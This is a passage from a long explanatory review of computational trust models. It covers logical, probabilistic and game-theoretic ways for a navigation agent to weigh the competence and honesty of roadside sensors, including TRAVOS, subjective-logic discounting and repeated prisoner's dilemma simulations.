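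Other writers choose a different third part. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, a record of a session on trust in business introduced by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, lists honesty, competence and reliability as the qualities to judge. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Banu argues that competence, predictability and responsiveness are together necessary and sufficient. Banu's definition of predictability includes having the relevant reasons to do what the truster relies on, so it overlaps with integrity.

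Reliability in Kiefhaber's sense is the hardest of these to fit into the two-part definition, as the example of the dead radio showed. Barber and Kim's definition avoids the problem because it refers to an ability to "deliver" correct information, which includes getting the answer across. The two-part definition still works, but competence now covers both a bad camera and a bad radio. To tell which fault to work around, an agent should count unanswered queries separately from wrong answers.

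## Definitions in logic: knowing what is true and saying what one knows

A logical definition of trust specifies what a navigation agent may conclude when a sensor sends it a message. It uses the terms "believe", "know" and "assert". An agent *believes* a statement if it treats the statement as true, whether or not it is. An agent *knows* a statement only if it believes the statement and the statement is true. An agent *asserts* a statement when it tells another agent that the statement is true. A roadside sensor has beliefs only in the sense that its software stores a conclusion, such as "blocked".

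Let N be the navigation agent, S a sensor, and P a statement such as "the road is blocked". Then NbP means that N believes P, NkP that N knows P, and SaP that S asserts P. A single arrow (→) means "if … then", and a double arrow (↔) means "exactly when".

### Trust as knowledge about a source

Mihnea Moldoveanu and Joel Baum of the University of Toronto study who knows what in networks of people. In *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms*, they define trust with two formulas:

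- Trust in integrity: Nk(SkP ↔ SaP)
- Trust in competence: Nk(P → SkP)

An agent N trusts another agent S if N trusts both S's integrity and S's competence. Trusting S's integrity means knowing that S asserts a statement P exactly when S knows P. Trusting S's competence means knowing that if P is true, S knows it.

Suppose the working sensor asserts that the road is blocked, and N trusts it.

1. N receives the message, so N knows SaP.
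2. N knows that S asserts only what it knows, so N knows SkP.
3. S cannot know something false, so N knows P, and the van should take another route.

This argument used only trust in integrity, because knowing P already implies that P is true. Oddly, this definition means that the frozen camera's integrity fails when it reports a clear road while a tree lies across it, because the camera asserts something it does not know, even though nobody has been dishonest.

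Trust in S's competence lets N draw conclusions from what S does not assert. If the road is blocked, S knows it (competence) and so asserts it (integrity). If S does not assert that the road is blocked, N can conclude that it is not. Together, the two formulas give Nk(P ↔ SaP), meaning that N knows that S asserts P exactly when P is true.

N may know that an agent's reports are accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent is competent or honest. For example, a repeater box that rebroadcasts the working sensor's reports can match the road perfectly while knowing nothing about it, like the doctor who only passes on an assistant's diagnosis.

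Inferences from silence can also be unreliable. In an example from Moldoveanu and Baum, the statement P is "B does not trust A". If A trusts B and B never mentions any mistrust, A can infer that B trusts her. Few people would rely on that inference, since people tend to keep mistrust to themselves. Moldoveanu and Baum also describe a weaker form of trust, in which what a source says is true but may not be the whole truth, so A can infer nothing from B's silence.

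Under these definitions, trust passes along a chain, so if N trusts S and S trusts a third source, N trusts the third source too. The proof treats "the third source is honest and competent" as a statement that S knows and therefore asserts. This requires N's trust in S to cover statements about other sources, which Alice's trust in Bob as a child-minder did not.

### Six properties of a source

Replacing "knows" with "believes" separates mistakes from lies. The logician Robert Demolombe did this with six properties of a source. Four are the virtues that Amgoud and Demolombe list, and the other two, validity and completeness, combine them. N trusts S to have one of these properties if N believes the corresponding formula in the table, where P can be any statement.

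| Property | What N believes | A sensor that lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | SaP → SbP | The hijacked sensor reports a clear road although its camera shows the tree |
| Competence | SbP → P | The frozen camera leads the software to conclude that a blocked road is clear |
| Validity | SaP → P | Any sensor that sends a false report, honestly or not |
| Cooperativity | SbP → SaP | A sensor detects the tree, but its owner sends warnings only to subscribers |
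| Vigilance | P → SbP | A sensor in thick fog reaches no conclusion while a tree blocks the road |
| Completeness | P → SaP | Any sensor that sends no warning when the road is blocked |

Validity follows from sincerity and competence. When S asserts P, sincerity lets N conclude that S believes P, and competence then lets N conclude that P is true. Similarly, completeness follows from vigilance and cooperativity, and it lets N conclude that P is false when S does not assert P. Neither converse holds, as the repeater box again shows.

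"Competence" means different things in these two accounts. Moldoveanu and Baum use it to mean never missing a truth, which is close to Demolombe's vigilance.

The formulas also show what N can learn from a false report. Suppose S reports a clear road and the van then meets the tree. Validity has failed, so sincerity or competence has failed too, but N cannot tell which from the report alone. This is why the navigation agent in the storm could not tell a frozen camera from a hijacked sensor. If N has separate grounds for trusting the sensor's sincerity, it can blame the camera or the software that reads it. If a technician tested the camera and software that morning, N should suspect whoever controls the messages.

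Amgoud and Demolombe assume a perfect communication channel, in which N always notices whether S has sent it a message. Their logic therefore cannot represent the sensor with the dead radio either, and N would have to count the sensor's silence as a lack of cooperativity.

### Trust tied to a goal

Demolombe's properties describe a source without regard to what the truster wants. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone include the truster's goal in their definition of trust. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they describe trust as a structure of beliefs and goals that requires the truster to have a theory of the other party's mind, and they argue against economists and game theorists who reduce trust to a probability.

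Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, describes their theory. The truster believes that its partner has the skill to do something (competence) and will do it (disposition). Trust differs from a forecast because the truster also has a goal. It wants the expected result, whereas a forecaster may expect rain without caring about it. The truster need not be pursuing the goal. Someone may never think about whether a neighbour pays his taxes and still be angry to learn that he does not, which shows that she had the goal all along.

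Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, turned the theory into logic. N trusts S to do an action in order to achieve a goal if four conditions hold:

1. N has the goal. It prefers futures in which the goal comes true.
2. N believes that S is capable of the action, meaning that S can carry it out.
3. N believes that S has the power to achieve the goal by the action, meaning that the goal holds after every possible way of carrying it out.
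4. N believes that S intends the action, meaning that S prefers to do it now.

Suppose N's goal is to know whether the road is blocked, and the action is to report what the camera shows. The sensor with the frozen camera has the capability and the intention, but it lacks the power because its report leaves N misinformed. The hijacked sensor has the capability and the power, but not the intention. The logic therefore separates the two failures, although most of what the two-part definition calls competence falls under power.

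The result depends on how N describes the action. If the action is just "send a report", the hijacked sensor intends it and does it, but lacks power, like the frozen camera. N can therefore distinguish a bad camera from a bad controller only if the action includes honesty.

Herzig and colleagues call trust here and now, as defined by these four conditions, occurrent trust. They add dispositional trust, which N can have before it needs anything from S. N then believes that S will have the capability, the power and the intention whenever certain conditions hold. For example, a navigation agent might trust a sensor on condition that it is daylight, the camera has electricity and somebody sends a query. When the van approaches and N believes that all the conditions hold, occurrent trust follows by a short proof. Herzig and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the conditions can hold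 together, so a sensor that sees only by day and answers queries only at night would satisfy the definition. They suggest an extra clause requiring N to consider it possible that all the conditions hold when it has the goal.

Herzig and colleagues define reputation with the same ingredients, but the belief belongs to a group. Its members publicly accept that S is capable, powerful and willing, even if some privately disagree. They compared this definition with five others. Only one of the five, a system called Regret, took a source's capability into account, and only two others took its intentions into account. eBay's rating system did neither.

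### What the logics can and cannot express

Logics that combine belief, goals, action and time are hard to compute with. Herzig's *A minimal logic of trust* therefore reduces the theory to a few simple parts. A fact changes when an agent that controls it attempts to change it. Suppose agent 1 controls the heating but only agent 2 controls the window. If agent 1 tries to turn on the heating and close the window, the heating comes on and the window stays open. Replacing "can" with control and "will" with attempt gives very compact versions of competence and disposition.

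The minimal logic's simplicity limits its use for studying information sources, because a goal can concern the physical world but not what an agent believes or knows. For example, N can have the goal that the van reaches the town, but not the goal of finding out whether the road is blocked.

Herzig also defines two negative attitudes. Distrust is the belief that S could achieve the goal but will not try. Mistrust is meant to be ignorance about S, such as N might have of a sensor that the town installed yesterday. But the formula for mistrust requires only that N does not believe that S has all the needed qualities, which is also true when N firmly believes that S is hostile. As written, every case of distrust is also a case of mistrust. The formula for distrust is too narrow for present purposes, because it excludes the frozen camera, whose willingness N does not doubt.

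Nygren restricted the logic of *A logic of trust and reputation*, a fuller treatment of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, to simple if–then rules of the type that many practical programs use. He tested the restricted logic on an internet forum where users decide whom to trust, and found that it could not express the whole case.

### Competence and disposition as probabilities

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) adds probabilities to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. Its logic, PRTL\*, describes agents that act in an uncertain world, observe only part of it, and have goals and intentions that others cannot see. It has separate operators for trust in competence and trust in disposition, each with a numerical bound. For example, one can write that A trusts B's disposition to complete a task with probability at least 0.9.

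A calculates B's competence by taking, for each situation A might be in, the best result B could achieve with any intention open to it. For disposition, A takes the worst result among the intentions B might really adopt. In both cases, A averages the results across situations, weighting each by how likely A thinks the situation is.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he turns the total into 40 dollars, then either shares it equally or keeps everything. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be a long-term investor, who will share, or an opportunist, who will not. Her trust in his competence is 1 because either type is able to share, but her trust in his disposition is 1/2 because only the investor would.

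In the road example, suppose N gives a 90% chance that a sensor is honest and a 10% chance that an attacker controls it and will always report "clear". The camera detects 95% of fallen trees. Trust in the sensor's competence to warn of a tree is then 0.95, since even a hijacked sensor could send the warning. Trust in its disposition is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This figure already includes the camera's errors, so multiplying it by competence would count them twice. An honest sensor with a frozen camera would score zero on both. Disposition here is therefore the chance that S will deliver, which is not the same as integrity.

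The number may also not be purely Alice's own estimate, because her trust in Bob's disposition depends on the intentions he might actually adopt, which she cannot observe. When Huang and colleagues calculate from her own expectations instead, including a one-in-four chance that even an investor keeps the money, her belief that Bob will share is only 3/8. They acknowledge the problem and describe an alternative operator based on the truster's expectations. This operator better fits the idea of trust as an estimate, since the original makes Alice's trust depend partly on how trustworthy Bob actually is.

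The logic is meant to let a program check whether a system has a property such as "the agent will eventually trust this sensor with probability at least 0.9". Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and every formula. This holds even when the formula concerns the beliefs of a single agent. An agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed, so the number of possible belief states can grow without limit.

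They then identify restricted versions that a program can check:

- If a formula looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and beliefs about beliefs go only to a fixed depth, checking takes at most exponential time. Huang and colleagues consider this version the most practical.
- Formulas about the indefinite future are checkable with a limited amount of memory (the problem is PSPACE-complete), but only for one agent's beliefs and under several further restrictions.
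- One narrow family takes only polynomial time, which is usually manageable. It concerns facts that stay true once they become true. An example would be "once the bridge has closed for good, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent will eventually be certain of it".

In 2019 Huang and colleagues had not yet written a program to do the checking, so the results show what is possible in principle but not how large a road network such a program could handle.

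### Sources that are usually right

The most serious objection to the earlier definitions is that real sources make mistakes. Suppose a sensor reports correctly on 99 days out of 100. N does not know that the sensor asserts P exactly when P is true, because that is false. By Moldoveanu and Baum's definition, N therefore trusts neither this sensor nor one that is right half the time, although a sensible agent would use the first sensor every day.

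Defining trust as knowledge also makes misplaced trust impossible, though misplaced trust is what a designer worries about. If the hijacked sensor lies on the morning after the attack, then the navigation agents did not trust it that morning, however confidently they relied on its report. Demolombe's definitions avoid this problem by treating trust as belief, which can be false, but in their basic form they are still all-or-nothing. After a single false report, N has to give up some belief about the sensor, and the definitions do not determine which, leaving that question to theories of belief revision.

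Trust may concern one statement on one occasion, so N might trust the sensor about the road today without believing that it is always right. As a defence, this does not help much, because N cannot know whether today is the hundredth day.

*Graded Trust*, by Demolombe, gives a better answer by separating two quantities that are often both called "trust". One is the regularity of the source, for example how often its reports are true. The other is the strength of the truster's belief in that regularity, which is close to what Kiefhaber calls confidence. After watching an old sensor for years, N may be almost certain that it is mediocre, and N may suspect, without much evidence, that a new sensor is excellent. A single grade would give the two sensors similar scores, although N should test the new one and has little more to learn about the old one.

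The grades can be words such as "low", "medium" and "high", which are easy to supply but awkward to combine. Amgoud and Demolombe rate a chain of reasoning by its weakest link. Suppose that a sensor is sincere in nine reports out of ten, that its sincere reports are right nine times out of ten, and that its insincere ones are always false. Then 81% of its reports are true, but the weakest-link rule gives 90%. The gap widens with longer chains. If ten relays in a row each pass a message on correctly with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the message arrives intact only about 35% of the time, while the rule still gives 90%.

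The rule works better for choosing between two conflicting arguments. In Amgoud and Demolombe's example, an informant says Luis is in a meeting, but the agent is more certain that he is teaching and so cannot be there. The agent should believe he is teaching, and can decide this without exact numbers.

Probabilities combine correctly. Huang and colleagues use them throughout and show how trust can change with evidence. At first, Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Alice is an active investor, who would invest nine times in ten, and a 1/3 chance that she is a passive one, who would invest three times in ten. When she does invest, the probability that she is active rises to 6/7. The model builder chooses the starting figure of 2/3. For a roadside sensor, an agent can do better than guess by counting how many of the sensor's earlier reports turned out to be true.

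## Probability models: scoring a source from its record

Suppose a navigation agent has followed up ten of a roadside sensor's reports, and eight were right. The obvious score is 8/10, but the same method would give a perfect score to a sensor that had been right once out of once. Many trust models avoid this by using the Beta distribution, a curve over all the values from 0 to 1 that the sensor's true accuracy might have. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, a trust model for agents from different organisations, start both at 1, which gives a flat line: every accuracy is equally likely. Each success then adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The score is the mean of the curve:

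score = α ÷ (α + β) = (right + 1) ÷ (right + wrong + 2)

Eight right and two wrong give 9/12, or 0.75. One right report gives 2/3, and a sensor with no record scores 1/2.

The curve also shows how sure the agent should be of the score. Teacy and colleagues define confidence as the probability that the true accuracy lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the ten reports give a confidence of about 58%. A record of 80 right and 20 wrong gives nearly the same score, 0.79, but a confidence of about 99%. A new sensor and one that has been right 500 times out of 1,000 both score 0.5, but confidence is much higher for the second.

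### Discounting a report

The agent can use this score to decide how much weight to give the next report. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) does this with "opinions", which divide a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability to assume when there is no evidence. The record of ten reports becomes a belief of 8/12 that the sensor is reliable, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. With a base rate of 1/2, half of the uncertainty counts towards belief, which gives 0.75 again.

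To discount a report, the agent multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by its trust in the source and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, Alice's trust in Bob is 0.5, and Bob's opinion has a belief of 0.45, a disbelief of 0.35 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Alice's resulting opinion has a belief of 0.225, a disbelief of 0.175 and an uncertainty of 0.60. If her trust were zero, she would discard his advice.

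*Information correction and fusion using belief functions* (Pichon, 2019) explains the reasoning with a broken watch. Nobody can tell from the watch whether the time it shows is correct, so it is no evidence for or against that time. If a sensor has a 10% chance of being unreliable in this sense and reports that an aircraft is either a glider or a helicopter, the observer should put 0.9 of their belief on "glider or helicopter" and leave 0.1 on "any aircraft".

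Discounting should use the share of a source's reports that are informed, not the share that are right. Suppose that blocked and clear are equally likely beforehand, and that the sensor with a score of 0.75 reports with complete certainty that the road is blocked. Discounting by 0.75 gives a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.25. Half of the uncertainty counts towards "blocked", so the agent puts the probability at 0.875, although the sensor is right only about 75% of the time. A source that knows the answer half the time and guesses otherwise is also right 75% of the time, so the correct discount for this sensor is 0.5.

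Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, avoid the problem differently. They require that when a source is completely certain of a claim, the truster should believe the claim exactly as much as it believes the source. The agent's disbelief in the sensor then becomes disbelief in the report, and the probability comes out at 0.75. The standard discounting formula doesn't meet this requirement. In their simulations, one of the formulas they designed to meet it was more accurate than the standard one on both of their measures.

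### Learning from disagreement

Counting right and wrong reports requires someone to find out which were right. Barber and Kim designed a method for agents that cannot find this out. An agent uses its estimate of each source's reliability to decide how far to revise its beliefs when reports arrive. It then measures how far each source's reports differ from the revised beliefs and lowers its trust in the sources whose reports differ most. Alternatively, it can learn about a source from the trust estimates of other agents.

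Learning from disagreement can fail, as in the case of the three sensors in the storm. Suppose each has a score of 0.75, their errors are independent, and blocked and clear are equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, each report multiplies the odds in its favour by 3. Two reports of "clear" and one of "blocked" leave odds of 3 to 1, so the agent believes with 75% probability that the road is clear. The working sensor disagrees with this belief and loses trust, while the frozen and hijacked sensors gain it, so the agent will give the only correct sensor even less weight next time.

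Jøsang and colleagues tested a related method, which lowers trust in sources that contradict each other and makes the larger cut to the source whose discounted opinion is more uncertain. They measured whether the larger cuts went to the sources whose opinions were further from the truth. When a bad source (right 10% of the time) faced a good one (right 90% of the time), the correlation between the bad source's error and the cut in its trust was 0.77. For a good source facing a bad one, it was −0.05, so the cuts were slightly harmful. Conflict helps to expose a bad source if the agent has a good one to compare it with. Otherwise the agent needs outside evidence, such as a van that drives down the road. Hunter and Tadey's *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* accordingly builds up trust from the accuracy of past reports.

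Barber and Kim later measured how quickly an agent's beliefs moved towards the truth, how far they overshot it and how far off they remained after settling. They found a trade-off between responding to changes and resisting noise. An agent could do better by combining other agents' recommendations with what it learned from disagreement, but this took more computing power and bandwidth.

The same trade-off appears in simple counting. Suppose a sensor has a perfect record of 100 reports when an attacker takes it over and makes every later report false. An agent that counts all reports equally needs 33 false ones before the score falls below 0.75, while an agent that counts only the last ten needs three. But an honest sensor that is right 90% of the time will have at least three errors in a given ten reports about 7% of the time, and its score will then fall below 0.75 even though it is still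 honest. Some systems also lower a score faster than they raise it.

### When other agents' opinions are wrong

An agent with little experience of a sensor can ask local agents for their counts and add them to its own. According to Teacy and colleagues, the result is as good as if the agent had seen everything itself, provided that the sensor behaves the same way towards everyone and the local agents report their counts truthfully. The toll company's sensors would break the first condition if they were honest only with the company's own vans, and a local agent would break the second if it reported false counts to discredit a rival.

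A local agent can also be honestly mistaken. Teacy (2005), in *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, allows for a sender that is lying and for one that has "a different world view". Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, mention incomplete information as well. TRAVOS makes no attempt to distinguish these causes. It compares each agent's past opinions with what the truster later experienced, in four steps:

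1. The truster converts the opinion into a score and finds its band, for example 0.6 to 0.8. A local agent that reports 8 good dealings and 2 bad ones with a sensor has given an opinion of 0.75, which falls in this band.
2. The truster looks up its own dealings after earlier opinions in the same band from the same local agent. Suppose 15 out of 20 went well.
3. It draws the Beta curve for 15 successes and 5 failures and works out how much of the curve lies inside the band. Here the answer is 0.67, which is the estimated accuracy of the opinion.
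4. It moves the mean and the spread of the opinion towards those of the flat curve, which represents no information, and keeps only 67% of the original distance. The 8 good and 2 bad dealings then count as about 3.2 and 1.1.

Without an adjustment to the spread, a liar could gain influence by inventing a huge record. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, the evidence so far gives a score of 0.66. Adding an opinion of 0.5 based on about 400 dealings lowers it to 0.61, but the same opinion based on about 10,000 dealings lowers it to 0.51.

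If instead only 5 of the 20 dealings had gone well, less than 0.1% of the curve would lie inside the band, and the truster would in effect ignore the opinion. Yet this record is as informative as the other one, because the sensors this local agent praises usually fail.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose chances of keeping an agreement ranged from 0 to 1, and 20 agents that gave opinions about them. They compared it with the Beta Reputation System, which ignores opinions far from the average and so depends on most opinions being accurate. When half the agents lied, TRAVOS improved with experience but the Beta Reputation System did not. When every agent added random noise to its opinions, the Beta Reputation System was slightly better at first, because the noise averaged out.

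When every agent lied, both systems did worse than a truster that always guessed 0.5. But the liars always reported 1 minus the true figure, so a truster could have recovered that figure by subtracting each opinion from 1.

Teacy and colleagues also assume that agents' behaviour does not change over time, which they acknowledge is often unsafe. A sensor hijacked after three years of good service, for example, violates this assumption.

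### Splitting the score into competence and honesty

A single score does not distinguish mistakes from lies. To separate them on a yes/no question, let c be the probability that the source's belief is correct, and h the probability that it reports that belief. Suppose that when the source lies, it reports the opposite of its belief, and that it lies as often when it is right as when it is wrong. A report is then correct if the source is right and honest, or if it is wrong and lies.

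P(correct) = hc + (1 − h)(1 − c)

A sensor with honesty h = 0.9 and competence c = 0.8 reports correctly with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A sensor with h = 0.8 and c = 0.9 also reports correctly with probability 0.74, so no record of right and wrong answers, however long, can distinguish the two.

Stranger combinations also fit. A source with h = 0.1 and c = 0.2 is mistaken 80% of the time and lies 90% of the time, yet it too is right 74% of the time, because most of its lies reverse a mistaken belief. This could happen if a programmer swapped the labels "blocked" and "clear" in a sensor's software and an attacker, unaware of the error, reversed the output.

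It is tempting to define trust as competence multiplied by integrity. For the north and south sensors this gives 0.72, which is close to the right figure. As a measure of what a report is worth, though, the product fails badly in other cases:

| Source | c | h | c × h | P(correct) | What the report is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled and consistent liar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It reveals the answer to anyone who reverses it |
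| An honest guesser | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| A dishonest guesser | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The product ranks the honest guesser above the liar, although the liar's reports are the only useful ones in the table. A correct formula does contain a product, but it measures each quantity by its distance from a coin toss:

2P(correct) − 1 = (2h − 1)(2c − 1)

If either bracket is zero, the report is worthless. If both are 1 or both are −1, the report is always true. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the report is always false, which is just as useful once the truster knows that it is always false.

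A truster can reverse a liar's reports only after recognising him as a liar, and a liar who notices the reversal can change his behaviour. He can best hide what he knows by lying at random half the time, because his reports are worthless at h = 0.5 however competent he is. Reversal also works fully only when there are two possible answers. If a known liar identifies an aircraft as a glider, the observer learns that it is an aeroplane or a helicopter, but not which.

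*Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* builds a similar split into discounting by allowing for a source that may be uninformed or may lie. The truster ignores the report to the extent that the source is uninformed, accepts it to the extent that the source is informed and truthful, and reverses it to the extent that the source is informed and lying. Suppose a sensor has a 60% chance of being informed and an 80% chance of being truthful. Its report of a blocked road puts 0.48 on "blocked" and 0.12 on "clear", and leaves 0.40 uncommitted. If the two conditions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a blockage is 0.68. The formula above gives the same result, since a source that knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses has a competence of 0.8. *Quality of Information Sources in Information Fusion* likewise criticises ordinary discounting for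 considering only whether a source is informed.

A single competence figure can make a bad source look good. The frozen camera, which always leads to a report of a clear road, is right on 99 days out of 100 but misses every blockage. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a source by two probabilities, the chance that it reports something when it is true and the chance that it reports it when it is false. If they are equal, as they are for the frozen camera, the report carries no information. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a review of methods for settling conflicting claims, describes models that estimate these two rates. The rates separate kinds of error, which the truster can observe directly by checking reports, whereas h and c separate causes of error.

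### Using a source's interests to separate the two

To estimate h and c separately, the truster needs cases in which only one of them changes, and a source's interests can provide such cases. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019), which describes software for analysing evidence, lists competence, veracity and accuracy as the components of a source's credibility. One of its tests is whether a report would serve any of the source's goals.

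Suppose the toll company has sensors on the free road beside its toll road and identical sensors on a distant road. It gains if drivers avoid the free road, but it has no business on the distant one. Its reports are right 80% of the time for the distant road and 40% of the time for the free road. Assume that the company is completely honest about the distant road and that its sensors are equally competent on both.

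1. On the distant road h = 1, so P(correct) = c, and therefore c = 0.8.
2. On the free road, 0.4 = 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.6h.
3. Therefore h = 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3.

On these assumptions, the company's sensors report what they detect on the free road only a third of the time.

The result does not depend heavily on the company being perfectly honest on the distant road. If h there were 0.9 instead of 1, competence would be 0.875 and honesty on the free road about 0.37. The assumption that competence is equal on both roads matters much more. If trees shade the free road and reduce the cameras' competence there to 0.6, then h is 0 and the company always lies. If the shadows are so misleading that competence is 0.4, then h is 1 and the company is always honest. An accuracy of 40% can therefore come from a dishonest company or from badly placed cameras. An agent could check by sending a van with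 its own camera, or by looking for other sensors whose accuracy drops on the shaded road.

Chance can mislead the truster too. With ten reports from each road, 80% and 40% correct means eight and four correct reports. Even if the sensors were equally accurate on both roads, twelve correct reports would split at least this unevenly in favour of the distant road about one time in twelve.

The formula also assumes that a source lies equally often whatever it believes, but the toll company would lie only when its sensors found the road clear. Suppose the free road is clear on nine days out of ten and competence is 0.8. An accuracy of 40% then means that the company lies 57% of the time when its sensors find the road clear. About 97% of its "clear" reports would be right, but only 13% of its "blocked" reports. An agent that applied h = 1/3 to both kinds of report would reverse "clear" reports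 that it should have believed.

Finally, a source may not have a definite belief to report or reverse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when an agent is unsure of a value, a question about it could be a request for a belief, the probability of each possibility or an expected value, and the definition of honesty has to change to match. If a sensor is 60% sure the road is clear, reporting "clear" might be an honest answer to one of these questions and a misleading answer to another.

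### One score or two

A single score is enough to decide whether to rely on the next report under the same conditions. Only P(correct) matters for that decision, and the north and south sensors are equally good. A single score also needs less data than two, and every checked report improves it. A second score depends on assumptions about stakes and competence, which can make an honest company look like a liar, as in the toll-road example. Teacy accepts that trust in people depends on whether they are "willing and able", but represents it by a single probability because a probability is easy to reason about.

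Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, also work with overall counts of good and bad outcomes. Their model is meant for agents whose behaviour is fairly stable, such as an airline that treats all its economy passengers alike, or a weather service whose accuracy depends on its equipment. They say the model could in principle handle several dimensions, such as timeliness and quality of service. A customer can observe both directly, so adding them is easier than separating honesty from competence.

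A single score can deal with a consistent liar. If a source is right 10% of the time, the truster can reverse its reports without knowing why they are wrong. TRAVOS loses this information because it discards inaccurate opinions, and a model with two numbers could do the same. But the reason for the errors affects how long reversal will work. A sensor with swapped labels will stay wrong until somebody repairs it, whereas a liar may start telling the truth when that would do the most harm.

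Separate scores for competence and honesty are useful when conditions change or when somebody can repair the source. A perfect camera would raise the north sensor's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.90, while perfect honesty would raise it only to 0.80. For the south sensor the figures are reversed. An owner who could afford one repair and knew only the shared score of 0.74 would choose wrongly half the time. Separate scores also help a truster that wants to use a source on a new topic, because competence and honesty vary by topic for different reasons.

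*A Survey on Truth Discovery* reports that most methods use a single reliability score. It describes one model in which the score can mean the probability that a source asserts the truth, that it both knows and tells the truth, or that it intends to tell the truth, depending on the application. In *Latent Credibility Analysis*, Pasternack and Roth object to methods that pass votes back and forth between sources and claims, because a resulting score such as 6 has no clear meaning.

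A navigation agent should use one score for routine decisions and estimate honesty separately only when it has evidence about honesty alone, such as a change in the source's interests or an inspection of its software. Without such evidence, the honesty estimate is the designer's guess. To be able to estimate honesty later, the agent can store each report with its topic, date, outcome and who stood to gain, instead of reducing the whole record to α and β.

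## Integrity as an interest in future dealings

A source's interests can both explain its honesty and help to measure it. A firm that sells road reports has a reason to make them accurate, because a customer who catches it lying may stop buying. Michael Smith and Marie desJardins of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, based a model of trust on this incentive in *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (2005). The model treats competence and integrity as separate unknowns. Competence is the probability that an agent succeeds in carrying out the action it intends. Integrity is the agent's commitment to keeping its reputation, which Smith and desJardins represent by how long the agent expects its dealings with a partner to last.

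### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Smith and desJardins tested the model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, two competing delivery firms might have navigation agents that swap road reports. An honest report helps the other firm, and a false one delays its vans. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

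| | The other agent is honest | The other agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| This agent is honest | 3 | 0 |
| This agent lies | 5 | 1 |

An agent scores higher by lying whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, 1 instead of 0 if the other lies). Two self-interested agents that meet only once will therefore both lie and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by being honest.

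If two agents meet repeatedly, a lie can reduce the liar's later payoffs. How much that matters to the liar depends on its discount factor, γ, the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Hazard and Singh's *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce* gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $90 today and $100 tomorrow, and so has a discount factor of 0.90 per day. In Smith and desJardins's game, γ is the probability that another round will follow. This has the same effect, because a payoff that arrives only 70% of the time is worth 0.7 of a certain one.

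Take a partner with a discount factor of 0.7, and suppose that one lie ends cooperation for good. The lie brings in 2 extra now. In every later round the partner gets 1 instead of 3, so the lie also costs

2 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 2 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 4.67

The partner stays honest. But if a lie would earn 9 in a single round, perhaps because both firms are racing for a large contract, the gain is 6 and the partner lies, although its character and patience are the same. In general, it stays honest only if γ is at least G ÷ (G + 2), where G is the immediate gain from lying. This threshold is 0.5 for a gain of 2, 0.75 for a gain of 6 and about 0.98 for a gain of 100. A partner that is trustworthy on small matters can therefore be untrustworthy on large ones.

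The calculation shows that honesty can be in an agent's interest, but not that agents will be honest. If each agent expects the other to lie in every round, lying is the best reply however patient they both are. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this under the folk theorem, the result that a repeated game between patient players usually has many stable outcomes, which here include constant lying. To predict what a partner will do, a truster needs to know what the partner expects as well as how patient it is.

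### Simulating honest, dishonest and calculating agents

Smith and desJardins varied the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs in each round by a random number with an average of 1. Most values were small, but a few were very large. An agent could therefore run a confidence trick, cooperating when the stakes were low and defecting when they were high. By the calculation above, defecting benefits the agent whenever the multiplier exceeds γ ÷ (1 − γ). For γ = 0.7 this threshold is 2.33, and the multiplier exceeds it in about one round in ten.

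They compared six strategies. Three were old: always cooperate, always defect, and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The other three calculated expected payoffs using both players' competence. Of these, one also used both players' values of γ, one only its own and one only its partner's. The strategy with both values used the lower one, because cooperating gains little if either player expects a short game.

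Each population began with 50 agents per strategy. In every generation all the agents played one another, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce. Smith and desJardins ran 25 experiments of 1,000 generations each, with different values of γ and competence, and reported three in detail.

| Chance of another round (γ) | Competence | Result after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
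| 0.9 | 1.0 | "Always defect" died out within a few generations, and no other strategy had an advantage |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | The two strategies that used their own γ eliminated all the others, including tit for tat |
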